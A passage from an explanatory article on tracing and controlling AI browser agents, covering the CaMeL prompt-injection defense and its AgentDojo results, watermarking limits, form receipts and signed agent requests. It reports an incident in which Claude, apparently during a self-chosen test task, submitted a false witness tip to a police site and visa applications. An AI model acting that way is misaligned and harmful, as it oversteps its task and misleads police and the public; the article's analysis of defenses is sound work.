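The insurer could require the value of lost property to come from the policyholder. If the assistant tried to submit €900, the software would find a label pointing to the airline's page, stop the form and ask the policyholder for the value.

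Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the data they read contains malicious instructions. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Seven percentage points seems a small loss for an agent that can send money or file claims. But the guarantees depend on someone having written the right rules, and a business may need many.

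CaMeL mainly protects against instructions from third parties, but the Philadelphia tip apparently happened without any. Anthropic's own test asked Claude to invent a task. A rule that witness statements must come from a witness would have stopped the tip, but few people would think to write one for a test on random web pages. A browser tool that submitted forms only on approved sites would have been simpler and would also have stopped the visa applications.

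The evidence for these guardrails also covers only parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues' survey lists 26 benchmarks and datasets and finds none that tests the whole chain, from the sources an agent reads to its actions and any recovery from mistakes. CaMeL's result shows that one kind of check can work with tolerable drawbacks, but not whether an investigator could reconstruct a run from the resulting records.

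### What the website sees

When an agent submits a form, the website usually has the submitted text, the time and a network address. The address might belong to an AI company, a cloud provider or the user's home connection, depending on where the browser runs. If it belongs to a cloud provider, the website's owner would have to ask the provider which customer was using it, and the provider may refuse to say without a court order.

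The police needed to know who had submitted the tip, and the marks that providers put in text and images don't show that. The tip was probably too short for a reliable watermark test, and Claude submitted it before Anthropic had announced its text watermark. Even if a test had clearly shown that Claude generated the text, a person could have copied it from a chat and sent the form by hand.

If Anthropic had used its own network address and published it, the police could have compared the address in the entry with a list of addresses belonging to AI companies. But they had no reason to investigate an anonymous message already marked as spam. Tip lines receive plenty of false information from people, and nothing in the entry would have made this message stand out.

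If a website gives every form a receipt number and the agent's log stores it, as with K-52, the two organizations can match their records without comparing texts and times. Anthropic could then have given the police the exact entry to look for, but it would still have had to notice the incident first.

### Signed requests

A more direct solution is for agents to identify themselves. Programs that visit websites have long been able to send a name with each request, but anyone can send a false one. Web Bot Auth, a proposal in development at the internet standards body IETF, adds a digital signature. It builds on the IETF's 2024 standard for signing web requests.

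The operator publishes its public key on its website. Each time its agent contacts another site, the operator's software signs the site's name and an expiry time, and includes a pointer to the public key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. The expiry time limits how long someone who copies the request can reuse it.

The basic signature doesn't cover the text an agent enters in a form. The operator can add a hash of the contents, which would let the site prove later exactly which words it received. The signature identifies the operator, not the user, so the police would still need the operator's log to find the account and the instruction behind a tip.

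By the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests, and Cloudflare was checking signatures for websites that use its services. AWS offered signing as a preview in the browser it provides for customers' agents, and Visa had announced a related scheme to help shops recognize agents that buy things for people. All of this was voluntary. A site that checks signatures can recognize an agent that signs, but it can't assume that an unsigned request came from a person.

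With signatures, the Philadelphia site could have labelled the tip as coming from an AI company's agent or refused it, and either choice would have made the false tip easier to handle. But a frightened witness might also ask an agent to send a tip to avoid contacting the police themselves. The police would lose that information if the site refused all agents, whereas with a signed tip they could identify which company to ask for the witness's account.
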